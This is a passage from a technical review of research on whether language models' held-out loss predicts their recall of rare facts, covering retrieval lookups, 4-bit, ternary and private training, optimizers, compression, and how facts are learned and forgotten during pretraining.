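The results without the database are the best evidence that loss on fact-bearing tokens predicts recall. In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on questions about invented authors. Loss on the returned values fell quickly under ordinary training but stayed high when the training loss excluded them. Loss on the other tokens was similar under both methods. A model trained with the returned values excluded should recall fewer facts by itself, and the LMLMs, which were trained this way, did score 8 to 14 points below the standard models on T-REx without the database. Their FActScores were about the same as the standard models', but the standard models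 scored so low that there was little room for a drop.

Zhao and colleagues compare only two training methods. They do not measure how closely fact-token loss correlates with accuracy across many models, which other researchers have done for average loss.

### KARLA and the size of the perplexity gain

KARLA adds lookups to a model that has already been trained. Crespin and colleagues fine-tuned four Qwen3 models on their synthetic paragraphs so that the models learned to query YAGO, a database of general knowledge. Each lookup returns a value and a short description of it. They use a normalized perplexity much like the one above and compare it with the ordinary perplexity of the same models fine-tuned on the paragraphs without queries. The perplexities below are for 1,389 paragraphs about subjects absent from the training paragraphs. PopQA is a set of short questions, limited here to those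 about little-known subjects.

| Parameters | Perplexity: plain fine-tuning | KARLA | PopQA: original model | KARLA | FActScore: original model | KARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.79 | 7.09 | 16.4% | 78.6% | 22.8 | 53.0 |
| 1.7 billion | 7.28 | 6.05 | 22.3% | 79.0% | 23.7 | 53.7 |
| 4 billion | 6.27 | 5.32 | 23.4% | 80.9% | 24.2 | 58.9 |
| 8 billion | 5.77 | 5.08 | 27.3% | 80.6% | 26.4 | 57.3 |

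The gain shrinks from 0.21 nats per token for the smallest model to 0.13 for the largest, perhaps because the larger models already know more of the values. The gain in PopQA accuracy is more than 50 points at every size. Average loss can also rank these systems incorrectly. The smallest KARLA model has a higher perplexity than the plain 8-billion-parameter model, 7.09 against 5.77, but its PopQA accuracy is nearly three times that of the original 8-billion-parameter model.

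The comparison is flawed because it uses a fine-tuned model as the baseline for perplexity but the original model as the baseline for the factual tests. Still, the fine-tuning paragraphs cover only a tiny part of YAGO, so they are unlikely to have taught a model the answers to half of PopQA.

When every database query failed, the KARLA models had higher perplexity than the plainly fine-tuned models, and their PopQA accuracy was within about two points of the original models'. The gain on short questions therefore comes from the database. The source of the FActScore gain is less clear, because KARLA also puts a short description of the subject into the prompt. Without that description, the smallest model's FActScore dropped from 53.0 to 24.5, barely above the original's 22.8. One of Zhao and colleagues' standard models, which had no description in its prompt, described the footballer Ko Itakura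 as a pop album. Stating in the prompt that he is a footballer probably prevents many errors by itself.

Crespin and colleagues also replaced all the facts about each of 400 subjects with those of another subject of the same type, giving Paris the population and location of London, for example. Without further training, KARLA gave the new answer to 96.1 percent of questions. A system like this repeats whatever errors its database contains, however low its perplexity.

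### Training without names

Cohen and colleagues replaced each name in the training text with a placeholder such as "PERSON74", which stays the same throughout a document but has no fixed meaning across documents. A model can then learn how sentences about birthplaces are written without learning where anyone was born. The researchers trained matched pairs of models with 135 million to 3 billion parameters, one on the original text and the other on the anonymized text, and fine-tuned both on each test.

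They also varied the share of detected names they replaced for a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The table gives average scores on factual tests with and without a supporting passage.

| Names replaced | Without a passage | With a passage |
|---|---|---|
| none | 34.1 | 43.1 |
| 50% | 20.9 | 44.5 |
| 75% | 9.0 | 47.3 |
| all | 2.9 | 48.1 |

Recall falls gradually as more names in the training text are anonymized, and it nearly vanishes when all of them are. Anonymizing names does not appear to harm language ability. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, a 1-billion-parameter model trained on anonymized text averaged 65.8, compared with 64.4 for its standard counterpart.

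The loss of recall seems to come mostly from the training text rather than the test questions. Cohen and colleagues normally anonymize the questions too, and a question about where PERSON74 was born can't be answered without a passage. But a model trained first on ordinary text and then on anonymized text still scored 28.5 without a passage, which it could not have done if the questions had been unanswerable.

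The model with the higher loss answered questions better when both models were given passages from a Wikipedia search. After training on 10 billion tokens, the anonymized model had an evaluation loss of 2.26, compared with 0.95 for the standard model. With the passages, the anonymized model scored 44.9 on Natural Questions and the standard model scored 35.7. But the gap in loss isn't a valid measure of how much worse the anonymized model is at predicting language, because the two losses appear to come from different versions of the text, and guessing which of many arbitrary placeholders comes next is hard. The standard model's loss is also surprisingly low, since a rough estimate for English web text is about 2.4 nats per token.

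### Tokens that predict test scores

Instead of deciding in advance which tokens carry facts, researchers can search for tokens on which a lower loss goes with a higher test score. Wu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks through Perplexity in the Wild*, did this with 32 models and 89 benchmarks. They measured each model's perplexity on individual tokens from RedPajama, a large public collection of training text, with 30 preceding words as context. For each token and benchmark, they then computed

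γ = Σ sign(y_k − y_l) · (rank(p_k) − rank(p_l))

where the sum runs over all pairs of models k and l, y is a model's benchmark score and p its perplexity on the token. If the models with higher scores also predict the token better, γ is strongly negative. Because the formula uses ranks, one model with an extreme perplexity can't dominate it.

The formula comes from Thrush and colleagues (2025), who applied the idea to whole documents. Wu and colleagues report that Thrush's group used it to select training data and got better models. Wu and colleagues kept roughly the 1 percent of tokens most strongly related to each benchmark, then built a small set by repeatedly adding the token that most improved the prediction of the scores.

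For most tokens, γ was close to zero. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that only a few tokens carry information about a benchmark. But with 32 models and billions of tokens, chance alone would produce many values near zero and a few extreme ones, so the shape of the distribution is weak evidence. They report that the method also works for models left out of the selection, which is more convincing.

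The benchmarks cover logic, mathematics, coding, language and knowledge. For the MMLU exams, which test knowledge of subjects such as chemistry and history, the selected passages tended to be about the subject of the exam. For logic and other general abilities, the selected tokens often had no visible connection to the task, and many were numerals or connecting words.

This agrees with Huang and colleagues' finding that loss on textbooks predicts MMLU scores better than loss on web pages does. It suggests that a developer interested in one field should measure loss on text from that field. It does not show that loss on the names and dates in such text predicts the scores better than loss on the other words does, or that loss on the selected tokens would predict false statements in a model's own writing.

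### Whether a low-perplexity statement tends to be true

Perplexity can also serve to compare statements under a single model. Lee, Bang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Few-Shot Fact-Checking via Perplexity*, gave examples from GPT-2:

| Statement | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Beyonce is one of the most famous singers in the world. | 23.03 |
| Washing hands prevents the spread of diseases. | 96.74 |
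| Washing hands helps the spread of diseases. | 201.10 |
| 5G network can spread diseases. | 826.70 |

The true statements have lower perplexities, but familiar wording also lowers perplexity. The statement about Beyonce is a familiar one, while the claim about 5G is false, oddly phrased and about an unusual subject. Only the two statements about washing hands share a topic but differ in truth, and their losses differ by 0.73 nats per token.

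Lee and colleagues then put a passage of evidence before each claim, measured the perplexity of the claim alone and chose a threshold below which they labeled it supported. On FEVER, a set of claims made by altering Wikipedia sentences, where guessing would give 50 percent accuracy, they reached 62 percent when they set the threshold with two labeled examples and 67 percent with 50 examples. On political and social claims about COVID-19, accuracy with 50 examples was 74 percent, less than the 77 percent from always choosing the more common label. Since the model is given the evidence, these results mainly test whether perplexity can identify claims that follow from a passage, not whether the model has learned the facts.

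In *Transferable and Efficient Non-Factual Content Detection via Probe Training*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested how well a model scores its own answers. Llama-2-7B answered 1,000 TriviaQA questions, and annotators marked each answer right or wrong. The researchers then measured, as Srey and colleagues did, how often a correct answer scored better than a wrong one, where chance is 50 percent.

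| Method | Result on TriviaQA |
|---|---|
| Least likely token in the answer | 57.6% |
| Average perplexity | 61.7% |
| Consistency of several answers to the same question | 76.9% |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal states | 83.9% |

A single wrong name or date can make an answer false, but the least likely token may have worked less well than the average because tokens can be unlikely for other reasons. In the example about Canberra, the least likely word for both models was "capital", and its probability doesn't show whether either model can identify the right city. The average's advantage is also uncertain, because each figure has a standard error of nearly two percentage points.

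Both measures are weak signs of truth. The last two methods do much better, which shows that the model has information these measures miss. An answer can have low perplexity because it is short and conventionally worded, and the model may give a different answer when asked again.

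## Training and compression methods that match on loss but differ on rare facts

Developers try to make language models cheaper to train and run, for example by using less precise arithmetic, faster optimizers or fewer weights. They usually accept a change if held-out loss hardly rises. Such a change could make a model lose rare facts without anyone noticing, because each fact appears in few training documents and may not appear in the held-out text at all.

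### Learning facts in 4-bit arithmetic

Most language models train with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. NVFP4, a format from the chip maker NVIDIA, uses 4 bits. Each number can take only 15 values, multiplied by a scale shared across a block of 16 numbers. This makes calculations faster, but the computer has to round the inputs of most multiplications.

Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, tested whether models trained this way learn rare facts as quickly. They trained small models on biographies of invented people, with six facts about each person, such as birth city, university and employer. They divided the people into nine equal groups and doubled the number of times the model saw each person from one group to the next, from once in the first group to 256 times in the last. Each biography gave the facts in a new order and used one of five wordings for each fact. To test recall,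 they gave the model a sentence cut off just before the fact, for example after "studied at", and checked whether its most likely next token was correct. Since the model always has to give an answer, every fact it fails to recall is an error.

They trained each model once with 16-bit multiplications and once with NVFP4, which they emulated by rounding the inputs. Their main measure is the exposure multiplier, the factor by which the 4-bit model needs more exposures than the 16-bit model to reach the same recall. They compute it in three steps:

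1. For each model, plot the share of facts recalled against the number of exposures.
2. At recall levels of 20, 30 and so on up to 80 percent, read off the exposures that the 4-bit model needs, n₄, and those that the 16-bit model needs, n₁₆.
3. Average log₂(n₄/n₁₆) over these levels. If the average is d, the multiplier is 2^d.

With a multiplier of 1.32, for example, the 4-bit model typically takes between 10 and 11 exposures to reach the recall level that the 16-bit model reaches after 8.

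In a second experiment, Lu and Zhang mixed biographies of 20,000 people into educational web pages, with the biographies making up 7.2 percent of the billion tokens. They measured held-out loss on web pages without biographies. The table gives the results for their main model size, with 95 percent intervals in brackets. At matched tokens, the 4-bit and 16-bit models have read the same text. The matched-loss comparison uses an earlier point in the 16-bit run, when its held-out loss equaled that of the 4-bit model.

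| Training text | Loss gap | Multiplier at matched tokens | Multiplier at matched loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies only | 0.5% | 1.32 (1.16–1.50) | 1.25 (1.13–1.38) |
| Biographies in web text | about 2% | 1.52 (1.35–1.71) | 1.22 (1.10–1.36) |

In both experiments, the multiplier was above 1 for all six pairs of runs, at both matched tokens and matched loss. When the models trained on biographies alone, the 4-bit model's final recall was 11 to 12 points lower than the other model's for facts seen two to four times, but within one point for facts seen 32 times or more. In web text, both models rarely learned facts seen eight times or fewer, and the gap was largest, at 17 points, for facts seen 32 times.

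Part of the difference comes from rounding during the test. When Lu and Zhang tested the 4-bit models with 16-bit multiplications, the multipliers fell to 1.26 and 1.30 at matched tokens. At matched loss they fell to 1.21 and 1.11, and the 1.11 is no longer clearly above 1. Scoring the probability of the correct answer instead of the model's first choice gave 1.19 and 1.09 at matched loss, neither clearly above 1.

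The comparison at matched loss in web text may also understate the difference. At the point where the losses matched, the 16-bit model had trained on 5 to 6 percent fewer tokens and had not finished the last phase of training, in which the learning rate falls to zero. There is therefore good evidence that 4-bit models recall fewer rare facts after the same training, but weaker evidence that they recall fewer at the same loss.

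### Why the loss gap is so small

Lu and Zhang derive a formula for how the delay affects the loss. They assume that 4-bit training delays the learning of every fact by the same factor m. If ℓ(n) is the 16-bit model's loss on the fact-bearing tokens of a fact seen n times, the 4-bit model's loss on that fact is ℓ(n/m). With m = 1.32, the 4-bit model knows a fact seen 8 times only as well as the 16-bit model knows one seen about 6 times.

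The validation biographies mention people in proportion to how often they occurred in training, so a fact seen n times counts n times as much as a fact seen once. If q(n) is the share of facts seen n times, the loss gap on fact-bearing tokens is

ΔL = Σ q(n) · n · [ℓ(n/m) − ℓ(n)] / Σ q(n) · n

The term in square brackets is close to zero for a fact that both models know well, even though the 4-bit model took longer to learn it. These are mostly frequent facts, which have the largest weights.

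With nine equal groups, the weights are 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256, which add up to 511. The facts seen 256 times supply half of all fact-bearing tokens in the validation text. Facts seen one to four times are a third of all facts but supply only 1.4 percent of those tokens (7 of every 511).

In Lu and Zhang's biographies, the 4-bit model's loss per fact-bearing token was 0.67 to 0.85 nats higher on facts seen one to four times, but at most 0.07 nats higher on facts seen 32 times or more. The average gap is 0.32 nats if every fact counts equally, but only 0.04 nats if facts are weighted by frequency, as they are in the validation text. The three rarest groups contribute more than 0.2 nats to the first average but only about 0.01 to the second. Including the other words in the biographies, which both models predict about equally well, reduces the gap to 0.5 percent of the total loss.

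How much this weighting hides depends on the number of rare facts, and real text probably contains far more rare facts than frequent ones. If the number of facts doubled each time the frequency halved, every group would supply the same number of fact-bearing tokens, and the gap on those tokens in the validation text would also be 0.32 nats. Even then, if fact-bearing tokens made up a tenth of the text, the overall loss would rise by only about 0.03 nats.

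In the web text experiment, frequency weighting reduced the gap less, from 0.53 to 0.32 nats, because the models needed more exposures to learn a fact and had not fully learned even some fairly frequent ones. But none of the held-out web pages mentioned the invented people, so the 2 percent loss gap must come from the 4-bit model's poorer predictions of other text.

*Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025) reports a similar dependence on frequency as models grow. Loss falls first on the most frequent facts, and only larger models reduce it on rarer ones. Improvements in average loss can therefore come from different facts at different model sizes.

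### How rounding delays learning

Rounding affects both the model's predictions and the gradient, which determines how to change each parameter to lower the loss. To separate the two effects, Lu and Zhang rounded only the numbers used to calculate the gradient. The loss rose by just 0.1 percent, but the model needed 1.13 times as many exposures to learn a fact. Adding similarly sized random noise to a 16-bit model's gradient had nearly the same effect, requiring 1.11 times as many exposures.

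The explanation involves Adam, the standard optimizer for language models. Adam divides each parameter's step by an estimate of how large that parameter's gradients usually are. If v is the average squared gradient and s² the average squared error from rounding, the step changes from

step ∝ g / √v

to

step ∝ g / √(v + s²)

where g is the contribution from one exposure to a fact. If s² equals r times v for every parameter, each exposure moves the model less and a fact needs √(1 + r) times as many exposures. For an error as large as the usual variation in the gradient, r is 1 and the multiplier is 1.41.

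Noise also moves the parameters at random, which makes it harder for the model to retain the small change from a single fact. To separate this effect from that of smaller steps, Lu and Zhang added noise at twice the NVFP4 level. The multiplier was 1.10 when the noise affected only Adam's estimate of gradient size and 1.33 when it also affected the update itself. About two thirds of the delay therefore came from random movement, though the uncertainty is large. Raising the learning rate to make up for smaller steps did not reduce the delay in this experiment or in NVFP4 training.

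The formula for smaller steps can roughly predict the multiplier from a finished 16-bit model. Across 17 kinds of rounding and noise, these predictions ranked the delays almost correctly but often underestimated them. For NVFP4, the formula gave 1.20, but the measured multiplier was 1.32. The formula also omits some effects of full 4-bit training, in which rounding errors do not average out to zero.

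### Remedies that reduce the loss gap

NVIDIA has published a training recipe that keeps a 4-bit model's loss close to that of a model trained at higher precision. Among other things, it keeps the final layers at higher precision and rounds gradients randomly so that errors tend to cancel. Lu and Zhang adapted the recipe to their small models and also tried several simpler remedies on biographies alone. NVIDIA's recipe lowered the multiplier on exposures from 1.32 to 1.17, which is a 42 percent reduction on the logarithmic scale they use.

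| Remedy | Loss gap removed | Exposure cost removed |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's recipe | 60% | 42% |
| NVIDIA's recipe with 8-bit gradient calculations | 58% | 46% |
| 16-bit multiplications for the last 20% of training | 46% | 35% |
| Simplified recipe | 42% | 34% |
| 8-bit gradient calculations only | 39% | 25% |

All five remedies removed a larger share of the loss gap than of the exposure cost, but the difference is statistically clear only for NVIDIA's recipe and the switch to 16 bits. In web text, NVIDIA's recipe removed 41 percent of the loss gap and an estimated 12 percent of the exposure cost. With only three pairs of runs, the 12 percent estimate is too uncertain to show whether the recipe helped with facts.

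Switching to 16 bits late in training did not help the model recall rare facts it had seen only before the switch. For facts it saw only after the switch, the recall deficit was still about half its usual size. Lu and Zhang suggest that earlier 4-bit training may delay the development of parts of the network that help recall many different facts.

These experiments do not show what happens in large models. Lu and Zhang's largest model had 96.6 million parameters, while a production model can be thousands of times larger, and no model was trained on more than a billion tokens. The invented facts appeared in a few fixed wordings, and the test used one of them. The effect persisted at the largest size, where the multiplier was 1.30 at matched tokens and 1.22 at matched loss.

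Faster arithmetic also lets a developer train on more text for the same cost. The extra text could make up for the delay if it repeats the same rare facts.

### Privacy noise and newly learned facts

Some developers deliberately add much larger noise to the gradients so that the model is less likely to reveal private information. This method, called differentially private training, limits how much the model can learn from any one passage. It usually calculates a separate gradient for each passage, caps its size and adds random noise to the sum. Smaller values of a parameter called ε mean stricter protection and require more noise.

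In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J-6B on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. These included 124 articles on artificial intelligence, mostly about products that did not exist when GPT-J was trained, and 231 new articles on science. They then had the model write an article from each title, and calculated its FActScore by using another language model to check its claims against the original articles.

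| Model | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuned without privacy noise | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Fine-tuned with ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuned with ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

Privacy noise mainly removed the benefit of fine-tuning. On AI articles, the model scored 1.3 points lower after fine-tuning with the strictest setting than before fine-tuning, but this difference could be due to chance. On 250 older Wikipedia articles that GPT-J had probably already read, fine-tuning with noise changed the score by less than a point. The noise seems to have prevented the model from learning new facts, but it doesn't seem to have made the model forget old ones.

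Ramesh and colleagues often found lower perplexity with privacy noise, but they measured it on articles the models wrote, not on held-out text. Whichever model does the scoring, this perplexity measures how predictable the generated writing is, and repetitive text can be extremely predictable. A lower value does not show that the private model would have a lower loss on real articles. The result is therefore a reason not to judge a model by the perplexity of its own writing, but it provides little evidence about whether held-out loss predicts factual errors.

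Noise can strongly affect whether a model learns rare facts. In a separate experiment, Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 for 15 rounds on invented facts about capitals and other subjects. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared only once per round. With noise at ε = 30, it needed 60 appearances per round. With more noise (ε = 13 or lower), it learned none of the facts, even those it had seen 900 times in total. The experiment used only five facts at each frequency, so the exact thresholds are uncertain, but noise clearly delayed learning much more than 4-bit arithmetic did.

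Large language models trained privately from scratch also seem to do worse. VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter Google model with ε = 2, had a FActScore of 43.2 percent on the AI articles, compared with 51.9 percent for Gemma 3, an ordinary model of similar size. But VaultGemma performs only about as well on standard benchmarks as GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, so its held-out loss is probably also higher than Gemma 3's. This comparison therefore can't separate the effect of privacy on facts from its effect on general ability.

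### Muon and Adam

Changing the optimizer can make rare facts easier to learn. Muon, a newer alternative to Adam, works on whole matrices of weights. It splits the accumulated gradient B of a matrix into separate components, written

B = U · S · Vᵀ

where S holds the strengths of the components, and then uses U · Vᵀ as the update. This gives every component the same strength. In an idealized memory where each fact has its own component, a frequent fact contributes a strong component and a rare one a weak component. Muon makes updates of equal size for both, so the frequent fact no longer dominates.

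*Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared Muon and Adam on a knowledge task in which some classes of facts were far more common than others. Both optimizers worked well on the common classes, but Muon did better on the rare ones.

Muon reaches a lower loss than Adam on ordinary text, so its better recall of rare facts does not show that models with equal loss can differ on rare facts. In a separate test with a 160-million-parameter model, Wang and colleagues measured a held-out loss of 3.57 nats with Muon and 3.92 with Adam after 10,000 training steps. The difference of about 0.36 nats is large enough to explain better recall without any special advantage for rare facts. A fairer comparison would stop the Muon run when its loss equals Adam's final loss and then test recall of rare facts.

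Some evidence suggests that the lower loss comes from better memory. Wang and colleagues applied Muon only to the parts of the network that other researchers have linked to storing facts, and used Adam for the rest. This gave a loss of 3.59 nats, nearly as low as with Muon throughout. Using Muon only for the matrices that determine which earlier tokens to attend to lowered the loss much less, to 3.89. But the weights linked to storing facts also do much else, so we can't tell from these results how much of the improvement comes from factual knowledge.

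### Ternary weights

*Linger and Lose* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026) measures how much models know about invented people when each weight can only be −1, 0 or 1, times a shared scale. It counts the number of bits by which a model's loss is lower than the loss from guessing. For example, guessing among 200 equally likely cities has a loss of 7.6 bits, so a model with a loss of 1.4 bits on the correct city has learned 6.2 bits. The model's knowledge capacity is the total number of bits it has learned about all the people, divided by its number of parameters.

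The table compares ternary models with 16-bit models of the same size that trained on the same text.

| Parameters | Higher loss, in nats | Increase in perplexity | Share of 16-bit capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 0.33 | 1.39 times | 36% |
| 10 million | 0.34 | 1.41 times | 24% |
| 25 million | 0.46 | 1.58 times | 9% |
| 50 million | 1.06 | 2.88 times | 6% |

Paudel and Sheshappanavar argue that loss hides most of the damage. Their figures show that a loss gap is a poor guide to the amount of knowledge lost, but they don't show that knowledge can disappear while loss stays the same. The loss gaps are large, and even the smallest is greater than the gap between GPT-Neo-2.7B and GPT-J-6B, whose FACTOR scores differ by seven points. Capacity also falls as the loss gap grows, as expected.

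The lowest capacities also overstate how many facts the models lost. The 25- and 50-million-parameter ternary models learned many facts before their measured capacity collapsed during training. At 50 million parameters, the collapse came only a third of the way through training in two of three runs. At 25 million parameters, Paudel and Sheshappanavar traced the increase in loss to the birth month alone, while predictions of the other details stayed about the same. No ternary model had learned the month, but after the collapse, the models gave the correct month much less probability than a random guess would.

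The capacity formula adds the losses on all attributes before calculating how much the model has learned. If the model gives the correct month a probability of one in a million, its loss on the month is about 16 bits higher than if it guessed at random. The formula subtracts these 16 bits from the bits the model has learned about the person's city, university and other attributes. Measured capacity can therefore fall sharply with almost no increase in wrong answers, because a model that guesses the month at random is already wrong 11 times out of 12.

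Switching to a learning-rate schedule that keeps the rate high until the last 10 percent of training raised ternary capacity by 2.7 times at 25 million parameters and 4.3 times at 50 million. Both ternary models then had about a quarter of the capacity of the corresponding 16-bit models, which is probably a better estimate of the effect of ternary weights in this experiment. The reduction in capacity was smaller when the models had fewer facts to learn. When models of every size were trained on facts about 371,000 people, the 50-million-parameter ternary model kept 78 percent of the 16-bit capacity. Replacing Adam with Muon for most of the network did not increase capacity under the improved schedule.

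### Compression after training

Developers can also compress a trained model by pruning, which sets some of its weights to zero, or by quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits. Comparing the original and compressed models tests more directly whether loss predicts factual accuracy, because both had the same training.

Jaiswal, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *Compressing LLMs*, compressed Vicuna models with 7 to 33 billion parameters. With the better pruning methods, perplexity did not change significantly until 45 to 60 percent of the weights were zero. But on FreebaseQA, a set of trivia questions, models pruned with every method lost more than 5 percent of their original accuracy once 30 to 35 percent of the weights were zero. Some models stayed within that limit when 20 to 25 percent of the weights were zero.

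Pruning in a regular pattern, which chips can process more efficiently, reduced accuracy by at least half in the worst cases. *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026) reports a drop in accuracy of over 97 percent on the same benchmark. Storing the weights in 8 bits reduced accuracy much less, by about 8 to 10 percent.

The pruned models seem to have lost facts rather than the ability to use text. Even with half or more of their weights set to zero, they could answer questions well when the prompt included a relevant passage. Their scores also fell less on MMLU, where they only had to choose among given answers.

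Jaiswal and colleagues call the increase in perplexity marginal in comparison with a crude pruning method, but an increase that looks small on such a chart may still matter. If perplexity rose from 6 to 7, for example, the loss would rise by 0.15 nats. Among the GPT-Neo and OPT models, a difference of that size went with a change of about six points in FACTOR accuracy. Vicuna has also been fine-tuned for conversation, so its perplexity on ordinary text is a less reliable measure than a base model's. Jaiswal and colleagues' results still show that a change developers regard as negligible can come with a clear drop in factual accuracy.

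Compression also makes newer models lose many correct answers. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (2026) compares Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers before and after compression. Of the PopQA questions the model had answered correctly before compression, it got 22.3 percent wrong after 4-bit quantization, 22.6 percent wrong after one method pruned 30 percent of its weights, and 35.0 percent wrong after another method pruned 5 percent. Overall accuracy may have fallen by less, because these figures do not count questions that the model answered correctly only after compression.

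The compressed model was often fairly confident in its new wrong answers. After 4-bit quantization, its median confidence in them was 0.50 for questions about little-known subjects and 0.60 for questions about well-known ones.

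## Loss and factual recall over the course of training

A model's held-out loss usually falls throughout pretraining, the first stage of training, which uses general text. Part of that fall happens before the model can recall any facts. Later, the model forgets some facts while its loss keeps falling.

### How recall begins

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) followed this process in a model with 44 million parameters. They trained it on biographies of 64,000 invented people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, major, employer and current city. For each person, they reserved 5 of the 25 sentence patterns for each attribute for testing, so the model could not succeed by memorizing sentences.

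They measured loss on the attribute values alone and compared it with a "no knowledge" baseline. This is the loss of a model that knows which values exist but nothing about any particular person. With 800 cities, 200 universities, 100 majors and 500 companies to choose from, the baseline comes to about 6.8 nats per attribute. Training went through three stages:

1. The model quickly learned what kind of value belongs in each sentence, such as a city after "is a native of". Loss fell to the baseline, while recall stayed near zero.
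2. Loss stayed at the baseline for a while. The more people there were, the longer this plateau lasted, almost in proportion.
3. The model began to connect people with their attributes. Loss fell below the baseline and recall rose.

An untrained model that assigns equal probability to all 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary has a loss of 10.4 nats on every token. The first stage therefore lowers the loss by at least 3.6 nats per attribute before the model recalls anything.

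The model changes during the plateau even though its loss stays flat. To recall someone's university, it has to use the person's name when predicting the university. Attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier token contributes to a prediction, at first gives more weight to the words that indicate the kind of attribute than to the name. Zucchet and colleagues saved the attention patterns from various points in one training run and used them in place of a new model's own. The new model had no plateau when it used patterns from after the first run's plateau.

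If some people appear more often than others in the training data, the plateau is shorter, but the model learns the rarer people more slowly. Training on a small group first and on everyone afterwards combined the shorter plateau with faster learning of the remaining people. With 128,000 people, this schedule gave 94.9 percent recall, whereas a model trained on only 83,000 of them throughout would have reached 63.3 percent on the full set.

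Zucchet and colleagues suspect that similar plateaus occur when a model trains on ordinary text. They would be hard to see in the average loss, because the model would reach them at different times for different skills and kinds of fact.

The researchers also tested the model on 16,000 people who did not appear in training. As soon as it began to recall the people in its training data, it also began to give confident wrong answers about these unseen people, and its loss on their attributes rose above the baseline. It was still less confident about them than about the people it had seen in training.

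As with the birth months in the ternary models, the higher loss comes with hardly any more errors, because a random guess among 800 cities is almost always wrong. The overconfidence matters mainly if the model can decline to answer, because guesses no longer come with low confidence.

This experiment may exaggerate the overconfidence. Each person appeared about 32 times on average, so hardly any fact occurred only once, and the training loss never penalized a confident guess about an unfamiliar person. New names keep appearing in ordinary text, and the argument of Kalai and colleagues implies that a model that minimizes its loss on such text should be less certain about them.

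### Facts gained and forgotten between exposures

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, tracked individual facts in OLMo, a model with published training data and checkpoints. They resumed the original training of the 7-billion-parameter version from checkpoints at 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, adding invented passages to some batches, such as one about the fortieth government of Mars. The model saw some passages once, some ten times word for word, and some ten times in different wordings, with repetitions 100 steps apart. After every step, they measured the log-probability of the key phrase in test sentences that repeated the passage, paraphrased it or combined several of its statements.

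The log-probability of a fact jumped after each exposure to it, then fell until the next. The jump was larger in the 7-billion-parameter model than in a 1-billion-parameter one, but no larger at later checkpoints than at earlier ones. Longer training therefore seems to add facts by supplying more exposures rather than by making the model learn more from each exposure.

If R is the share of the gain that remains t steps after its peak, forgetting roughly follows

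R(t₂) − R(t₁) = −a · log(t₂/t₁)

where a is the decay constant. The model loses as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000, so forgetting is fast at first and then slows down. At the middle checkpoint, the decay constant for exact sentences was 0.25 after word-for-word repetition and 0.21 after varied repetition. Word-for-word repetition gave larger gains at first, but by the end of the experiment the two methods had produced similar results.

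If exposures come too far apart, the whole gain disappears before the next one. Chang and colleagues call the longest interval at which a model can still learn a fact the learnability threshold. To see how it works, suppose that a fact starts with a probability of 0.001, that each exposure raises its log-probability by 0.6 nats, and that a fixed share of the accumulated gain survives until the next exposure. (Real forgetting does not remove a fixed share, but the principle is the same.)

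| Share of the gain that survives | Gain after many exposures | Probability of the fact |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.0 nats | 0.40 |
| 50% | 1.2 nats | 0.003 |
| none | 0.6 nats | 0.002 |

The first fact becomes likely enough that the model may well state it. The other two stay improbable however long training continues.

The average loss can fall steadily even while the model learns and forgets individual facts. Held-out text contains many facts, and at any point in training the model has just seen some of them and is forgetting others, so the fluctuations nearly cancel out in the average. The model also keeps getting better at facts that appear often and at everything else that helps it predict text.

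Training conditions also affect how much a model retains. When Chang and colleagues cut the batch size from 2,048 to 128 sequences, each exposure produced a larger gain, but the model forgot it faster. They estimated that the smaller batch size reduced the number of training tokens before a gain vanished completely by a factor of dozens. Lu and Zhang found that rounding in 4-bit training also slows the accumulation of facts.

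*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) counteracted forgetting by adjusting how often four invented texts appeared while a 1-billion-parameter model trained. To retain each text, the model needed it to make up roughly 0.003 percent of the training data, or 30 million tokens per trillion. This estimate is rough because the measured probability fluctuated strongly. Few obscure facts make up anywhere near that share of a model's training data.

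### Recall across checkpoints of open models

Du and colleagues found that closed-book accuracy rose almost linearly as loss fell across the checkpoints of three models. Studies of open models mostly plot recall against the amount of training rather than loss. They show that models learn some kinds of facts much earlier than others.

*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* found that OLMo's recall of the English facts it tested came close to its final level early in training. *Time Course MechInterp* (2025) tested OLMo-7B at 40 checkpoints between 20 and 838 billion tokens and again after 2.7 trillion. When the answer was a name, the model ranked the correct one among the ten most likely tokens fairly early, but learned to rank it first in a separate step.

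*LMEnt* (2025) reports a different pattern: the model acquired the most facts in the last stretch of training, when the learning rate was lowest. A low learning rate may help the model keep what it learns. Chang and colleagues found that the latest of their three checkpoints forgot repeated passages more slowly, but the difference disappeared when they trained all three at the same learning rate. In *LMEnt*, the curves also differed between relations such as country and religion.

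*From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (2025) tested 50 checkpoints from the first 4 trillion tokens of one training run and 5 from a final stage that used 150 billion tokens of higher-quality text. Scores on a benchmark built automatically from a field's own texts rose throughout and leveled off later than multiple-choice scores did. The improvement was clearest in the final stage.

Within one training run, accuracy on a broad test such as TriviaQA, which mixes common and rare facts, can track loss very closely. For one kind of fact, however, the same drop in loss may improve recall a lot at one point in training and hardly at all at another. Accuracy on a test of only well-known facts may stop rising long before the loss stops falling.

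### Continued pretraining

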